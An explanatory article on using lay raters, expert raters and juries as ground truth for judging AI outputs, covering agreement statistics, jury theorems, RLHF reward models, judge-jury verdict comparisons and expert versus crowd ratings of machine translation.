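# Lay juries and expert raters as the ground truth for judging AI outputs

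## What it means to treat human judgment as ground truth

In machine learning, the ground truth is the judgment that researchers treat as correct when they score an AI system's output or another rater. It sometimes comes from a measurement or a proof, but for much of what people ask of AI systems, such as medical advice, translations and summaries, it comes from human raters. Developers use the raters' judgments to compare and train models, so the choice of raters partly determines what the models learn to do. These can be lay raters, who have no professional training in the subject they judge, or expert raters, who judge outputs within their own profession.

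Suppose a patient asks a chatbot what to eat with pancreatic cancer, and the chatbot recommends a low-fat diet. A lay rater would probably score the answer well, since it resembles ordinary advice on healthy eating. A specialist dietitian would fail it, because the disease often impairs digestion, patients lose weight, and fatty foods help them regain it. According to *Pancreatic cancer nutrition* (2026), a patient guide from the British hospice Dorothy House, people commonly ask whether they should follow a low-fat diet, and the answer is no. Pancreatic Cancer UK's *What diet should I eat with pancreatic cancer?* advises patients who have lost weight to cook with butter or ghee and drink full-fat milk, with extra digestive enzymes for fattier meals. Bad advice to cancer patients has already reached the public. *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in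 the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, concerns dangerous recommendations in the summaries that Google places above its search results.

Using human judgment as ground truth requires deciding whose score counts when raters disagree. If a lay rater gives an answer about nutrition five points and a dietitian gives it one, the average is three, a score neither would defend. Dropping contested answers from the test would hide errors that could hurt someone.

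### Who the judges are

| Judge | How they come to judge | What they see | Time | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Sign up online and earn a fee per task | One output or a pair, with short instructions | Seconds to minutes per item | None |
| Volunteers | Put themselves forward, unpaid | Often whatever they pick | As long as they like | Rare |
| Juries | Organisers draw them from the public | The evidence and arguments in one case | Minutes to weeks | Court juries deliberate; some others only vote |
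| Citizen panels | Organisers sample the public | Proposed rules or policies, often with briefings | One online session to several weekends | Some deliberate, some only vote |
| Experts | Researchers recruit them for their credentials | The output, sometimes with reference material | Minutes to hours per item | Usually none; some settle differences afterwards |

These arrangements are typical, but studies depart from them. Amazon's Mechanical Turk is the best-documented early market for crowdworkers. *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) described how it works. A requester posts a short form, sets the fee and decides how many answers to buy for each item. Workers choose their tasks. The requester can exclude workers who fail a small test or whose earlier work other requesters rejected too often. Accounts are anonymous, and one person can hold several in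 violation of the rules, so ten answers may not come from ten different people.

What a judge sees can matter as much as who the judge is. Jurors hear two sides attack each other's case, while crowdworkers often see a single confident answer that nobody contests. Researchers also withhold information on purpose. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of misinformation and language models, the two raters saw a claim and its topic but not which system had generated it. To compare lay and expert raters fairly, researchers should give both the same task. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) comes close to this, since its three communication specialists used the same criteria, scale and questions as the crowdworkers.

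In practice, raters don't always fit the labels "lay" and "expert". *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how users evaluate language models, used five volunteers from the researchers' own laboratory as raters, and one of their tasks was to rate how funny a set of acronyms was. The volunteers were not a representative sample of the public, and there are no credentialed experts in that task.

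### Disputes over fact, quality and norms

People might disagree about the diet answer in several ways. They might dispute whether a low-fat diet helps this patient, which is a question of fact; whether the answer is clear and kind, which is a question of quality or taste; or whether a chatbot should give dietary advice to cancer patients at all, which is a question about norms.

A factual question has an answer that does not depend on the raters, so their approval cannot make the low-fat diet right. The quality of an output depends on the people it is for. For the acronym task, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* accepts that reasonable people often disagree about what is funny, and a professional comedian's score would not prove other raters wrong. For norms, the judge's standing also matters, because the people who must live under a rule may reject a well-informed judge who had no standing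 to set it.

The wording of a question can determine whether it asks for a preference or for a judgment that could be true or false. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* illustrates this with the 2016 British referendum. Asking voters whether they "prefer" to stay in the European Union invites a preference, while asking whether membership is "better for the UK" seems to invite a judgment that could be true or false. The ballot asked what the country "should" do, and whether that question has a factual answer depends on how one reads "should" and on one's view of ethics. Rating forms have the same problem. A form that asks "Which answer do you prefer?" collects preferences, and a developer who reads the results as a measure of accuracy is treating them as answers to a question the raters weren't asked.

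Not every question that looks factual has one answer. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) describes a dialogue in which one speaker asks another to hook an engine to a boxcar and send "it" to another town. Readers disagree about whether "it" means the engine or the boxcar, and only a later remark about filling it with oranges points to the boxcar. In one large collection of such judgments, annotators disagreed on 64.3% of the items, but ambiguity accounted for only about an eighth of those disagreements. Even for parts of speech, experts and non-experts were divided over the same cases, such as whether "stone" in "stone lion" is a noun or an adjective, and more detailed guidelines did not eliminate the hard cases. Some researchers therefore treat disagreement as information rather than error.

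### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how much raters agree with one another, or with themselves when they rate the same output again. Validity is how well their ratings measure what they are meant to measure. If ten lay raters all approve the low-fat diet, their ratings are reliable but are not a valid measure of medical accuracy.

Percentage agreement is the simplest measure of reliability, but it flatters raters who give the same verdict most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

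κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Say two raters each accept 80 out of 100 chatbot answers. They both accept 70, both reject 10 and split on the other 20, so p_o is 0.80. p_e is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each rater had accepted half of the answers, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60. Kappa depends on the mix of items as well as on the raters, so comparing it between studies is risky. The usual verbal labels, such as "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60, are conventions with no evidence behind them.

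Basic kappa is for two raters and unordered categories. The intraclass correlation is for numerical scores. It measures the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items, and some versions are also lower when one rater is consistently harsher than the others. Krippendorff's alpha can be used with any number of raters, missing ratings and several types of scale.

Some raters score more harshly than others, which is a problem when their scores are treated as ground truth. The two raters in *Beyond Belief* scored the same 180 claims for trustworthiness, and their averages were 3.53 and 2.75. They differed mostly in the middle and upper part of the scale, so the researchers could not correct for the gap by subtracting a constant.

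Human agreement about AI output is often modest. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports correlations between pairs of human raters, where 1 means their scores rise and fall together and 0 means no relation. For the overall quality of an answer, the correlation was about 0.45 in health, finance and everyday topics alike. For hallucinations, where a model makes things up, it was only 0.30 to 0.37, although this is the more factual question. This may be partly because the hallucination labels varied less, which tends to lower a correlation.

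Experts disagree too. The specialists who rated empathic communication mostly agreed, but they had some reasonable disagreements, so the researchers did not treat expert labels as ground truth. Instead, they asked whether crowds and models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) takes a similar position on subjective evaluation.

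Low reliability limits validity, because raters who contradict each other cannot all be measuring the same thing well. High reliability does not guarantee validity, though. Under strong assumptions, statisticians can estimate accuracy from agreement alone, but agreement does not distinguish shared knowledge from shared mistakes. The central finding of *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* is that users' ratings of language models reflected what they expected of a model more than how it performed, which makes the ratings less valid as a measure of performance. If users share an expectation, asking more of them will not remove its effect on the ratings.

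### What a majority vote can and cannot fix

The classic argument for using many judges is a theorem that the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern statement. A group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and is right or wrong independently of the others. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group and approaches 1, if only odd sizes are counted to avoid ties.

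Take 11 people who vote without deliberating. The majority is right when at least six of them are, so the probability is

P = Σ C(11, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(11 − k), summed over k from 6 to 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 11. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 such voters the figure is about 98%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2%. Extra voters strengthen whatever tendency the individuals have. If most lay people believe in the low-fat diet, a bigger lay crowd will approve it more dependably.

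Independence is the harder condition to meet. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but the same witness or the same half-remembered health advice can still mislead them all. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, say this problem arises in many expert panels and arguably in every courtroom. The Stanford entry also lists shared concepts and methods as common influences, so experts who learned from the same textbooks can be misled together too.

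Suppose instead that three quarters of the questions are straightforward, and each voter gets them right with probability 0.7. The remaining quarter are misleading, and each voter gets those right with probability 0.3. Average individual accuracy is still 0.6, but a majority of 11 is now right only about 71% of the time. No crowd, however large, can do better than 75%, because a huge crowd gets nearly all of the misleading questions wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove more generally that when voters are more often competent than not across the problems they face, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off below certainty if some problems mislead most voters. In their example, an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera, so adding jurors does not help him.

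The effect of deliberation is less clear. Deliberation can spread an error, and on the classical account it threatens voters' independence. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that exchanging information can make each voter more competent, which matters more once one accepts that the voters shared evidence anyway. They also cite a result for groups in which each member may simply copy an opinion leader. A large group of this kind remains nearly infallible only if the chance of copying is below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is each voter's chance of being right. For voters who are right 60% of the time, that limit is one in six.

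All of this assumes that one option is correct. When the question is whether an acronym is funny, a larger sample gives a better estimate of what people find funny, but there is no correct answer beyond that.

### From crowd labels to training targets

AI developers came to rely on crowds largely because experts were too expensive at the scale they needed. Uma and colleagues write that most large language datasets once had two or three experts label each item. Adjudication then produced a single gold label, the answer that later raters and models had to match. Crowds could produce labels faster and at a fraction of the cost.

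Snow and colleagues gave early evidence that cheap labels from crowdworkers were good enough. They had crowdworkers rate 100 news headlines for six emotions and for overall positive or negative tone. They collected ten ratings for each, 7,000 in total, for $2. Averaging four crowdworkers' ratings was typically enough to match one expert, judged by correlation with the other experts, although for fear even ten fell slightly short. In another task, workers decided which sense of the word "president" a sentence used. They voted nine to one against one of the expert labels, and they were right, because the label had classed the president of Egypt as the head of a company. But the researchers had picked tasks that they expected non-experts to find natural and learnable. Any fluent reader can tell a head of state from a chief executive, and most errors are slips that averaging removes, unlike the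 error about the low-fat diet.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) extended the use of human ratings from evaluating models to training them to produce outputs that human raters, or a model imitating them, approve of. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the method as a loop. The system being trained produces some behaviour, and a person picks the better of two samples of it, a method known as pairwise comparison. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by scoring each sample. The first system then adjusts its behaviour to maximise the predicted scores, and a person compares samples of the new behaviour. For a chatbot, the samples are answers to the same question.

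The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead for A predicts that raters choose it about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices. The formula allows for random slips but has no term for a bias that raters share. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this type of training, warns that ignoring raters' irrationality or systematic bias can lead to poor inferences about what they want. If the raters prefer the low-fat diet, the reward model learns to score it above the correct advice, and the chatbot learns to recommend it.

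## Judges and juries deciding the same criminal trials

Comparing a group of raters with a different kind of rater might expose a bias the whole group shares, which comparing its members with one another will not. Two large comparisons of this kind come from American criminal trials. A lay jury deliberates and returns a verdict, and the professional judge who heard the same evidence can record the verdict he or she would have given. Neither verdict is a gold label, because in most trials nobody learns for certain whether the defendant committed the crime.

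### Two comparisons, half a century apart

Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel published the first comparison in *The American Jury* (1966). They had reports from 555 judges on 3,576 trials from 1954, 1955 and 1958, in 47 states and the District of Columbia. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) gathered similar data in 2000 and 2001 on felony trials in Los Angeles, the Bronx, Washington, DC, and Maricopa County, Arizona. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) used the NCSC data to repeat Kalven and Zeisel's analysis. The NCSC asked judges to record their own verdicts before they heard the jury's. It also asked jurors how strong and complex they found the evidence, whereas Kalven and Zeisel had only the judges' opinions.

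The table covers the trials in which the jury reached a verdict. The percentages come from *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006).

| | 1950s: jury acquitted | 1950s: jury convicted | 2000–2001: jury acquitted | 2000–2001: jury convicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge would acquit | 14.2% | 2.3% | 12.8% | 5.5% |
| Judge would convict | 17.9% | 65.6% | 17.6% | 64.1% |

Judge and jury agreed in about 80% of the 1950s trials and 77% of the later ones. But both convict most defendants, so they would agree 62% of the time even if their verdicts were unrelated. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is only 0.47 for the 1950s trials and 0.38 for the later ones. These figures also leave out hung juries, which cannot reach a verdict. Counting them as disagreements lowers agreement to about 75% and 71%.

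When judge and jury disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. In the 1950s, cases where the jury acquitted but the judge would have convicted were nearly eight times as common as the reverse. In the NCSC data, they were about three times as common (51 trials against 16).

Agreement varied widely by site, from 64% in Washington and 66% in the Bronx to 88% in Los Angeles and 89% in Maricopa County. Juries in Maricopa County were slightly harsher than the judges, but the numbers are small enough that this could be chance. Eisenberg and colleagues warn against reading too much into such local differences, because prosecutors and defence lawyers choose which cases to settle before trial. If Bronx juries have a reputation for acquitting, different cases will reach them. The NCSC picked two of its four sites because of concern about hung juries, so the sample does not represent the country.

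The two verdicts also carried different weight. The jury's decided what happened to a person, while the judge's was an answer on a form.

### Why they disagree

Agreement between judges and juries hardly fell as cases became more complex, which is evidence against the idea that jurors get lost in difficult cases. When NCSC judges rated the complexity of the evidence as low, they agreed with the jury in 131 of 172 trials (76%), and when they rated it as medium, they agreed in 84 of 104 (81%). Using the jurors' own ratings, the corresponding figures were 84% and 75%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agreement also varied little with the complexity of the law, from 78% in the simplest cases to 72% in the most complex.

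However, the judges rated the evidence as highly complex in only 13 of these trials, and agreed with the jury in seven of those. The result is good evidence about ordinary felony trials but weak evidence about cases that depend on subjects such as toxicology or accounting.

The strength of the evidence mattered much more. In a subset of the 1950s trials, judge and jury agreed in 91% of the cases that the judge considered clear but only 59% of those the judge considered close. In the NCSC trials, judges and jurors rated the strength of the evidence on a seven-point scale. When the judge placed a case at the midpoint, juries convicted about half the time and judges would have convicted 65% of the time. One point further towards the prosecution, the figures were nearly 80% for juries and over 90% for judges. Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that judges and juries respond to the evidence similarly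 but that juries require more of it to convict. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for the jurors' characteristics, the type of charge and the location.

This explanation makes much of the disagreement a dispute about a norm. The law requires proof "beyond a reasonable doubt", and two people can read the evidence identically but differ over how much doubt is reasonable. When researchers in an older study asked people to state the standard as a probability, however, judges said 89% and jurors said 79%, which suggests, against this explanation, that jurors would convict more readily. But people may not apply the threshold they state. Vidmar (2011), in *The Psychology of Trial Judging*, adds that judges often know about a defendant's criminal record when the jury does not, so some of the gap may come from different information.

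Judges and juries also agreed less about the strength of the evidence than about the verdict, so they could reach the same verdict with quite different views of the case. Spencer sorted their ratings of the evidence into weak, medium and strong, and they matched in only 56% of trials, with a kappa of 0.22.

### Estimating accuracy when nobody knows the truth

Spencer, a statistician, showed that the agreement rate can give an estimate of how often juries are right. Suppose that judge and jury each reach the correct verdict with probability p and that their mistakes are independent. With only two possible verdicts, they agree when both are right, which has probability p², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². The agreement rate a is therefore

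a = p² + (1 − p)² = 2p² − 2p + 1.

Solving for p gives two answers:

p = 0.5 × (1 ± √(2a − 1)).

Spencer uses the larger one. For the NCSC trials, a is 0.77, so 2a − 1 is 0.54. Its square root is about 0.73, which makes p about 0.87. On this estimate, the jury was wrong in roughly one trial in eight. For the 1950s trials, p is 0.89, or one error in nine trials.

The smaller solution for the NCSC trials is 0.13, which would mean that judge and jury agree mainly because both are usually wrong. The agreement rate cannot rule this out, so anyone who prefers the larger solution needs outside reasons to believe that courts are right more than half the time.

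The assumption that judge and jury make mistakes independently is the one most likely to fail. They hear the same witnesses, and a case that is hard for one is probably hard for the other. Shared mistakes raise agreement without raising accuracy. If they account for 6.5 percentage points of the 77% agreement rate, the jury's estimated accuracy drops from 87% to 82%.

The formula also assumes that judge and jury are equally accurate. The jury's estimated accuracy is again about 82% if judges are better by ten percentage points, and rises to 92% if juries are better by the same amount. Spencer thinks it more likely that judges are at least as accurate on average, because they have experience and additional information, and so treats 87% as an optimistic figure for the jury. Readers who doubt that judges have this advantage have less reason to treat 87% as an upper limit.

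A verdict can be "correct" because it matches what the defendant did, or because it properly applies the standard of proof to the evidence in court. Acquitting a guilty person is an error in the first sense but can be correct in the second. The formula works for either sense as long as its assumptions hold.

To separate wrongful convictions from wrongful acquittals, Spencer fitted a more elaborate model to the NCSC data. It treats actual guilt as an unobserved variable and infers it from the pattern of verdicts and ratings of the evidence. His preferred version gives these estimates:

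| | Jury | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of convicting a defendant who is not guilty | 25% | 37% |
| Chance of acquitting a defendant who is guilty | 14% | 2% |
| Share of convictions that are wrong | 10% | 13% |
| Overall accuracy | 83% | 88% |

Under the model, about 28% of defendants were not guilty. Out of 100 defendants, the jury would convict about seven who were not guilty and acquit about ten who were guilty. The judge would convict about ten who were not guilty and acquit one or two who were guilty. The judge would make fewer mistakes in total but would wrongly convict more people, which American law treats as far worse than wrongly acquitting them. With these numbers, the jury is the better decider for anyone who considers a wrongful conviction more than about two and a half times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

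The estimates are rough. The 12-point gap between how often judges and juries convict the innocent has a standard error of 10 points, so it may not be real. The model also assumes that judge and jury err independently, given the defendant's guilt or innocence and the ratings of the evidence, which would be false if strong but misleading evidence fooled them both. Spencer says the numbers justify only further studies. His distinction between the two kinds of error is more secure, and it also applies to judging AI outputs, where two raters can be equally accurate overall while one accepts far more wrong answers than the other.

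### Giving judges and lay people the same misleading information

Real trials can show that judges and juries differ, but not which is better. MacCoun (2005), in *Comparing Legal Factfinders*, argues that nobody can assume the judge's view is superior, except perhaps on a narrow legal technicality. He prefers to give both groups a task for which a theory of good reasoning specifies what should and should not affect the answer. In 1993 he could find only two experiments that directly compared judges' and jurors' judgments. MacCoun says there had been considerable progress by the time Robbennolt (2005) reviewed such comparisons in *Evaluating Juries by Comparison to Judges*.

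Inadmissible evidence makes a good test because it should not change the verdict. In a 1994 experiment that Vidmar describes, Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos gave judges and lay people a hypothetical case about a defective product. Some participants learned an inadmissible fact, some learned it and were told to disregard it, and a control group never saw it. The fact shifted the decisions of both judges and lay people, and the instruction to disregard it did not reduce its effect on either group.

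Later experiments on judges had more mixed results. Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski (2005) found that judges could not disregard a plaintiff's criminal record, a privileged conversation with a lawyer or the sexual history of an alleged rape victim, but could disregard the results of an illegal search and an inadmissible confession. Training may therefore help judges with particular, familiar problems without making them better in general at ignoring information they should disregard.

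The same team had earlier tested judges for five common errors of reasoning. According to a summary on the legal news site Above the Law, the judges were less swayed than lay people by how a choice is worded and less prone to judge probability by resemblance to a stereotype. They did no better than lay people at resisting an irrelevant starting number, ignoring what they knew about how events turned out, or judging their own abilities. The $75,000 minimum for a federal case acted as one such starting number. Judges who first had to decide whether a claim exceeded it awarded significantly less in damages than judges who had not considered the question. According to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan (2016) found that knowing the outcome biased judges' assessments of negligence.

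Expertise seems to help more with numerical scales. In a 1999 study, judges and lay people broadly agreed about the characteristics of a set of injuries, but the lay people awarded more money and their awards varied more. They lacked a shared sense of what an injury was worth in dollars. Lay raters might have a similar problem when they have to score an answer out of 100 with no examples to anchor the scale.

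These experiments are simulations, and Vidmar cautions that they may exaggerate bias. In a real trial, a forbidden fact is only one of many pieces of evidence, and both sides present arguments. The experiments still weaken the idea that professional judgment is a reliable standard for grading lay judgment, since professionals have many of the same flaws.

### Do jurors follow the messenger?

If jurors cannot follow an expert witness, they may believe the one with the better credentials or the more confident manner. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed an influential theory of when this happens. People who are willing and able to examine an argument are persuaded mainly by its quality. People who are less willing or less able to do so are swayed more by superficial cues, such as the speaker's attractiveness or the number of arguments.

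MacCoun is fairly optimistic about jurors. Most tests of the theory used advertisements, which people have little reason to study, whereas deciding a legal case is absorbing. In one experiment with mock jurors, even those less inclined to scrutinise the evidence responded to the quality of the arguments. Extra effort may not help much, since even very large cash rewards for accuracy have not consistently improved decisions in engaging tasks.

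That answers the worry about jurors' motivation better than the worry about their ability. A juror may try hard to follow two toxicologists and still be unable to tell which is right, and the theory predicts that the juror will then give more weight to credentials. The NCSC finding on complexity does not settle whether jurors can follow such evidence, because so few of its trials were highly complex. Agreement with the judge would not prove that the jurors had understood the science either, because the judge may also have misunderstood it.

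On scientific questions, a judge is closer to a lay rater than to an expert rater. American judges decide whether to admit expert testimony, based partly on whether a theory is testable and what its error rate is. When Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state judges in 2001, the judges overwhelmingly supported these standards, but only 5% could explain what it means for a theory to be falsifiable, and only 4% clearly understood error rates. In an experiment by Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff, flaws in the design of a psychologist's research made no difference to whether Florida judges admitted it as evidence. AI developers could have the same problem if they recruit a doctor to rate answers about statistics, or a lawyer to rate answers about medicine.

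### What deliberation changes

Condorcet's theorem gives a reason to prefer twelve independent voters to one, but jurors spend hours influencing one another. This discussion appears to change little. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries, real and simulated. One of the most dependable findings, which goes back to Kalven and Zeisel, is that the first-ballot majority's preferred verdict becomes the final verdict more than 90% of the time.

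In *A Jury of One*, Waters and Hans found a similar pattern among the NCSC juries. Juries convicted in 89% of cases where a substantial majority first voted to convict, and acquitted in 87% of cases where a substantial majority first voted to acquit. But 62% of jurors reported changing their minds at least once during the case, and 24% reported doing so during deliberation. A fifth said they did not lean towards either side until deliberation began. Only 9% said they started to lean during the opening statements, contrary to the courtroom lore that trials are won there.

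The timing of the first ballot may help reconcile these findings. Some juries vote at once and then argue from fixed positions. Others discuss the evidence first, so their first ballot already reflects some deliberation. Hans, Diamond and colleagues (2024), in *Judgment by Peers*, a review of lay participation in courts around the world, say that delaying the vote is likely to help the group recall more facts and leads to fewer hung juries.

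The voting rule also affects the discussion. In experiments by Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington, juries that had to be unanimous discussed more of the key facts and were more likely to correct mistaken statements. Jurors who held the minority view also participated more. *Fair Juries* (Diamond and Hans, 2023) describes an experiment by Samuel Sommers in which some mock juries were all white and others had four white and two Black members. The mixed juries deliberated longer and more accurately. New information from Black jurors was only part of the reason, because white jurors also made fewer factual mistakes when they sat on a mixed jury.

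A unanimous verdict can conceal disagreement. The NCSC asked jurors what they would have decided as a "one-person jury". By the most conservative count, 38% of juries included at least one member whose own verdict differed from the group's. Some of these jurors may have thought the question was about their view before deliberation, so they may not have been suppressing an objection. Even so, recording only the final verdict makes these juries look more certain than they were, and keeping only one agreed label per AI answer would do the same for raters.

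Many countries use mixed courts, in which lay and professional judges decide cases together, usually with equal votes. Studies reviewed by Hans and colleagues show that the professionals dominate the discussion and the lay judges rarely disagree with them. A classic study of German courts found that lay judges seldom affected verdicts but had some influence on sentences. Someone who wants both expert and lay views of an AI output may therefore do better to collect them separately.

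### Six jurors or twelve

In *Williams v. Florida* (1970), the US Supreme Court allowed states to use six-person juries in criminal cases. *Better by the Dozen* (2020), an article by the federal judges Patrick Higginbotham and Lee Rosenthal with Steven Gensler, recounts that the Court called the traditional number a "historical accident", and argues that it was wrong to think size made little difference. Smaller juries are less predictable, and a single juror with extreme views is more likely to pull a damages award far up or down.

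The effect of jury size on representation is easier to measure. Shari Diamond and colleagues recorded the make-up of 277 civil juries drawn from a pool that was about 25% Black. Of the twelve-person juries, 2.1% had no Black member, compared with 28.1% of the six-person juries. Random selection alone would produce a difference in this direction. If a group makes up a quarter of the pool, about 3% of twelve-person juries (0.75^12) and 18% of six-person juries (0.75^6) would have no member from that group.

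Evidence that jury size changes verdicts is weaker. Some mock-jury experiments reviewed by Devine and colleagues found no effect on verdicts, and one found that participation was more equal in groups of six. Most cases are probably clear enough that six people and twelve people reach the same verdict. A larger group matters most when the relevant knowledge or experience is uncommon, because a small group may contain nobody who has it.

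### Cost and acceptance

Few criminal defendants reach a verdict at trial. In 2012 the Supreme Court noted that guilty pleas accounted for 97% of federal convictions and 94% of state convictions. States that moved to six jurors hoped to save money, but according to Diamond and Hans the change has saved little time.

One benefit of using juries is legitimacy. In a survey by MacCoun and Tom Tyler, 63% of respondents chose the unanimous twelve-person jury as the most accurate of four designs, and 59% chose it as the fairest. Nearly two-thirds of countries use lay people in some criminal cases, and Hans and colleagues attribute much of the recent growth in this practice to distrust of professional courts. Argentina's provinces have introduced juries, and Japan introduced mixed courts after several wrongful convictions in death penalty cases.

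Uruguay abolished its jury system after an unpopular acquittal, and Norway replaced all-lay juries with mixed courts, delivering its last jury verdict in 2019. A common complaint is that juries do not explain their verdicts. Spain requires its jurors to give reasons, with help from a legally trained clerk. People may accept a lay decision because they recognise themselves in those who made it, but the losing side also wants to know why it lost. A crowdworker's score alone gives people neither reasons nor a decision-maker in whom they can recognise themselves.

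### What AI raters usually lack

In court, each side has a lawyer with a strong incentive to expose the other side's errors. AI outputs are usually judged without such an opponent, although researchers have tried to provide one by having AI systems argue opposing sides.

The rules of evidence also keep irrelevant or unfairly prejudicial material from jurors, even if judges apply them imperfectly. Raters, by contrast, see a chatbot's answer with its confident tone, length and any impressive-looking references intact.

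Jurors also have far more time than crowdworkers. The jury in the financial crimes trial of Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, deliberated for four days over 18 counts. The jury that convicted the police officer Derek Chauvin of murdering George Floyd took a day and a half.

Finally, jurors have a duty to decide. They cannot pick an easier case, and their verdict has consequences for the defendant. It is unclear how much this improves their judgment. Some researchers found mock jurors more lenient than people who believed they were deciding a real case, some found them less lenient, and some found no difference. Drawing on research on accountability, MacCoun makes the more specific prediction that people who must answer to an audience whose views they do not know will tend to question their own reasoning in advance, whereas people who know the audience's view will tend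 to move towards it. Jurors are usually in the first position, because the two sides want opposite verdicts. A crowdworker is in the second if they can guess which answer the requester expects and may lose the fee for giving a different one.

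## Translations and fiction rated by professionals and general readers

A translation is easier to check than a jury's verdict, because anyone who reads both languages can compare it with its source. If a rater approves a sentence that means the opposite of the original, a translator can point to the mistake. Machine translation is therefore a good field for studying what lay raters miss. Its researchers were comparing types of rater well before chatbots became popular, partly because lenient ratings had led some of them to announce success too early.

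### A premature claim of human parity

In 2018, Microsoft researchers claimed that their system had reached "human parity" in translating news from Chinese to English, meaning that people's scores for its translations and for human ones showed no statistically significant difference. Under this definition, a machine reaches parity sooner if raters notice less. Microsoft's raters were bilingual crowdworkers, who scored single sentences in random order on a scale from 0 to 100.

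Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) re-examined the claim in *Attaining the Unattainable*. Half of the Chinese test sentences turned out to be translations from English, which made them easier for the machine because translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. Systems that translate one sentence at a time are also prone to using names or pronouns that clash with the previous sentence, and raters who see sentences in isolation cannot notice these errors. Microsoft had also given no details of the crowdworkers' linguistic expertise.

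Toral and colleagues then ran their own comparison with two professional translators and three bilingual researchers who had no translation qualifications. The raters ranked English versions of each sentence in 49 news stories by Microsoft, Google Translate and a human translator, and could see the neighbouring sentences. For stories originally in Chinese, the raters as a whole ranked the human translation significantly above Microsoft's. For stories originally in English, the difference disappeared.

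The professionals saw a bigger difference between the human translation and Microsoft's than the non-experts did. On a scale that the researchers calculated from the rankings, the human translation led by 1.05 points among the professionals and by 0.38 points among the non-experts. The non-experts' difference was not statistically significant. Agreement between raters, measured by kappa, was low in both groups, at 0.25 for the professionals and 0.13 for the non-experts. Two professionals are too few to represent a profession, but a much larger study soon produced similar results.

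### Marking every error

WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, runs the field's main competition. Researchers use its human ratings as ground truth to compare systems and to test software that scores translations automatically. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-rated English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations from the 2020 competition. For each language pair, they took ten translations of the same texts, some by machines and some by people. Six professional translators rated them, and three of the six assessed each passage.

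These raters had to highlight each error, up to five per passage, and label its type and severity, rather than give an overall impression. A major error is a mistake in meaning or grammar and adds five points. A minor error is a smaller imperfection and adds one point. A passage with one major and three minor errors scores 8, and lower scores are better. Minor punctuation errors add only 0.1, but leaving the comma out of "Let's eat, grandma" is a major error because it changes the meaning. A passage too garbled to analyse scores 25.

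Freitag and colleagues tried weights from one to ten for a major error and chose five because it best combined stable rankings with an ability to tell systems apart. Nobody has shown that a mistranslated phrase is exactly five times as bad as an awkward one, so one system's narrow lead over another may depend on the weights.

The new ratings overturned the old ranking. The table gives the positions of five of the ten Chinese-to-English translations.

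| | Original WMT crowd (9 rated) | Crowdworkers, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation A | not rated | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Human translation B | 9th | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| VolcTrans | 1st | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| DiDi | 2nd | 9th | 9th | 9th |
| THUNLP | 8th | 1st | 7th | 7th |

Crowdworkers in the original evaluation ranked human translation B last, behind eight machine translation systems, while professionals ranked it second, behind only the other human translation. This reversal exaggerates the effect of expertise because the crowdworkers compared each output with another English translation, not with the Chinese source. A good translation could therefore lose points for being worded differently.

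The two middle columns make a fairer comparison because Freitag and colleagues gave crowdworkers and professionals the same simple scale and showed both groups the source text. The crowdworkers still placed translation B seventh. Their average scores for all ten translations lay between 4.83 and 5.11, so tiny differences determine their ranking. Their averages are also noisier, because each passage received one rating from crowdworkers and three from professionals.

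Crowdworkers did better on English to German. Using the simple scale, they ranked the two ordinary human translations first and second, as the professionals did. But they put the best human translation only 0.20 points ahead of the best machine translation, while the professionals put it 1.21 points ahead. A developer who relied on the crowd would have known that the human translations were better but would have thought that the machine had nearly caught up.

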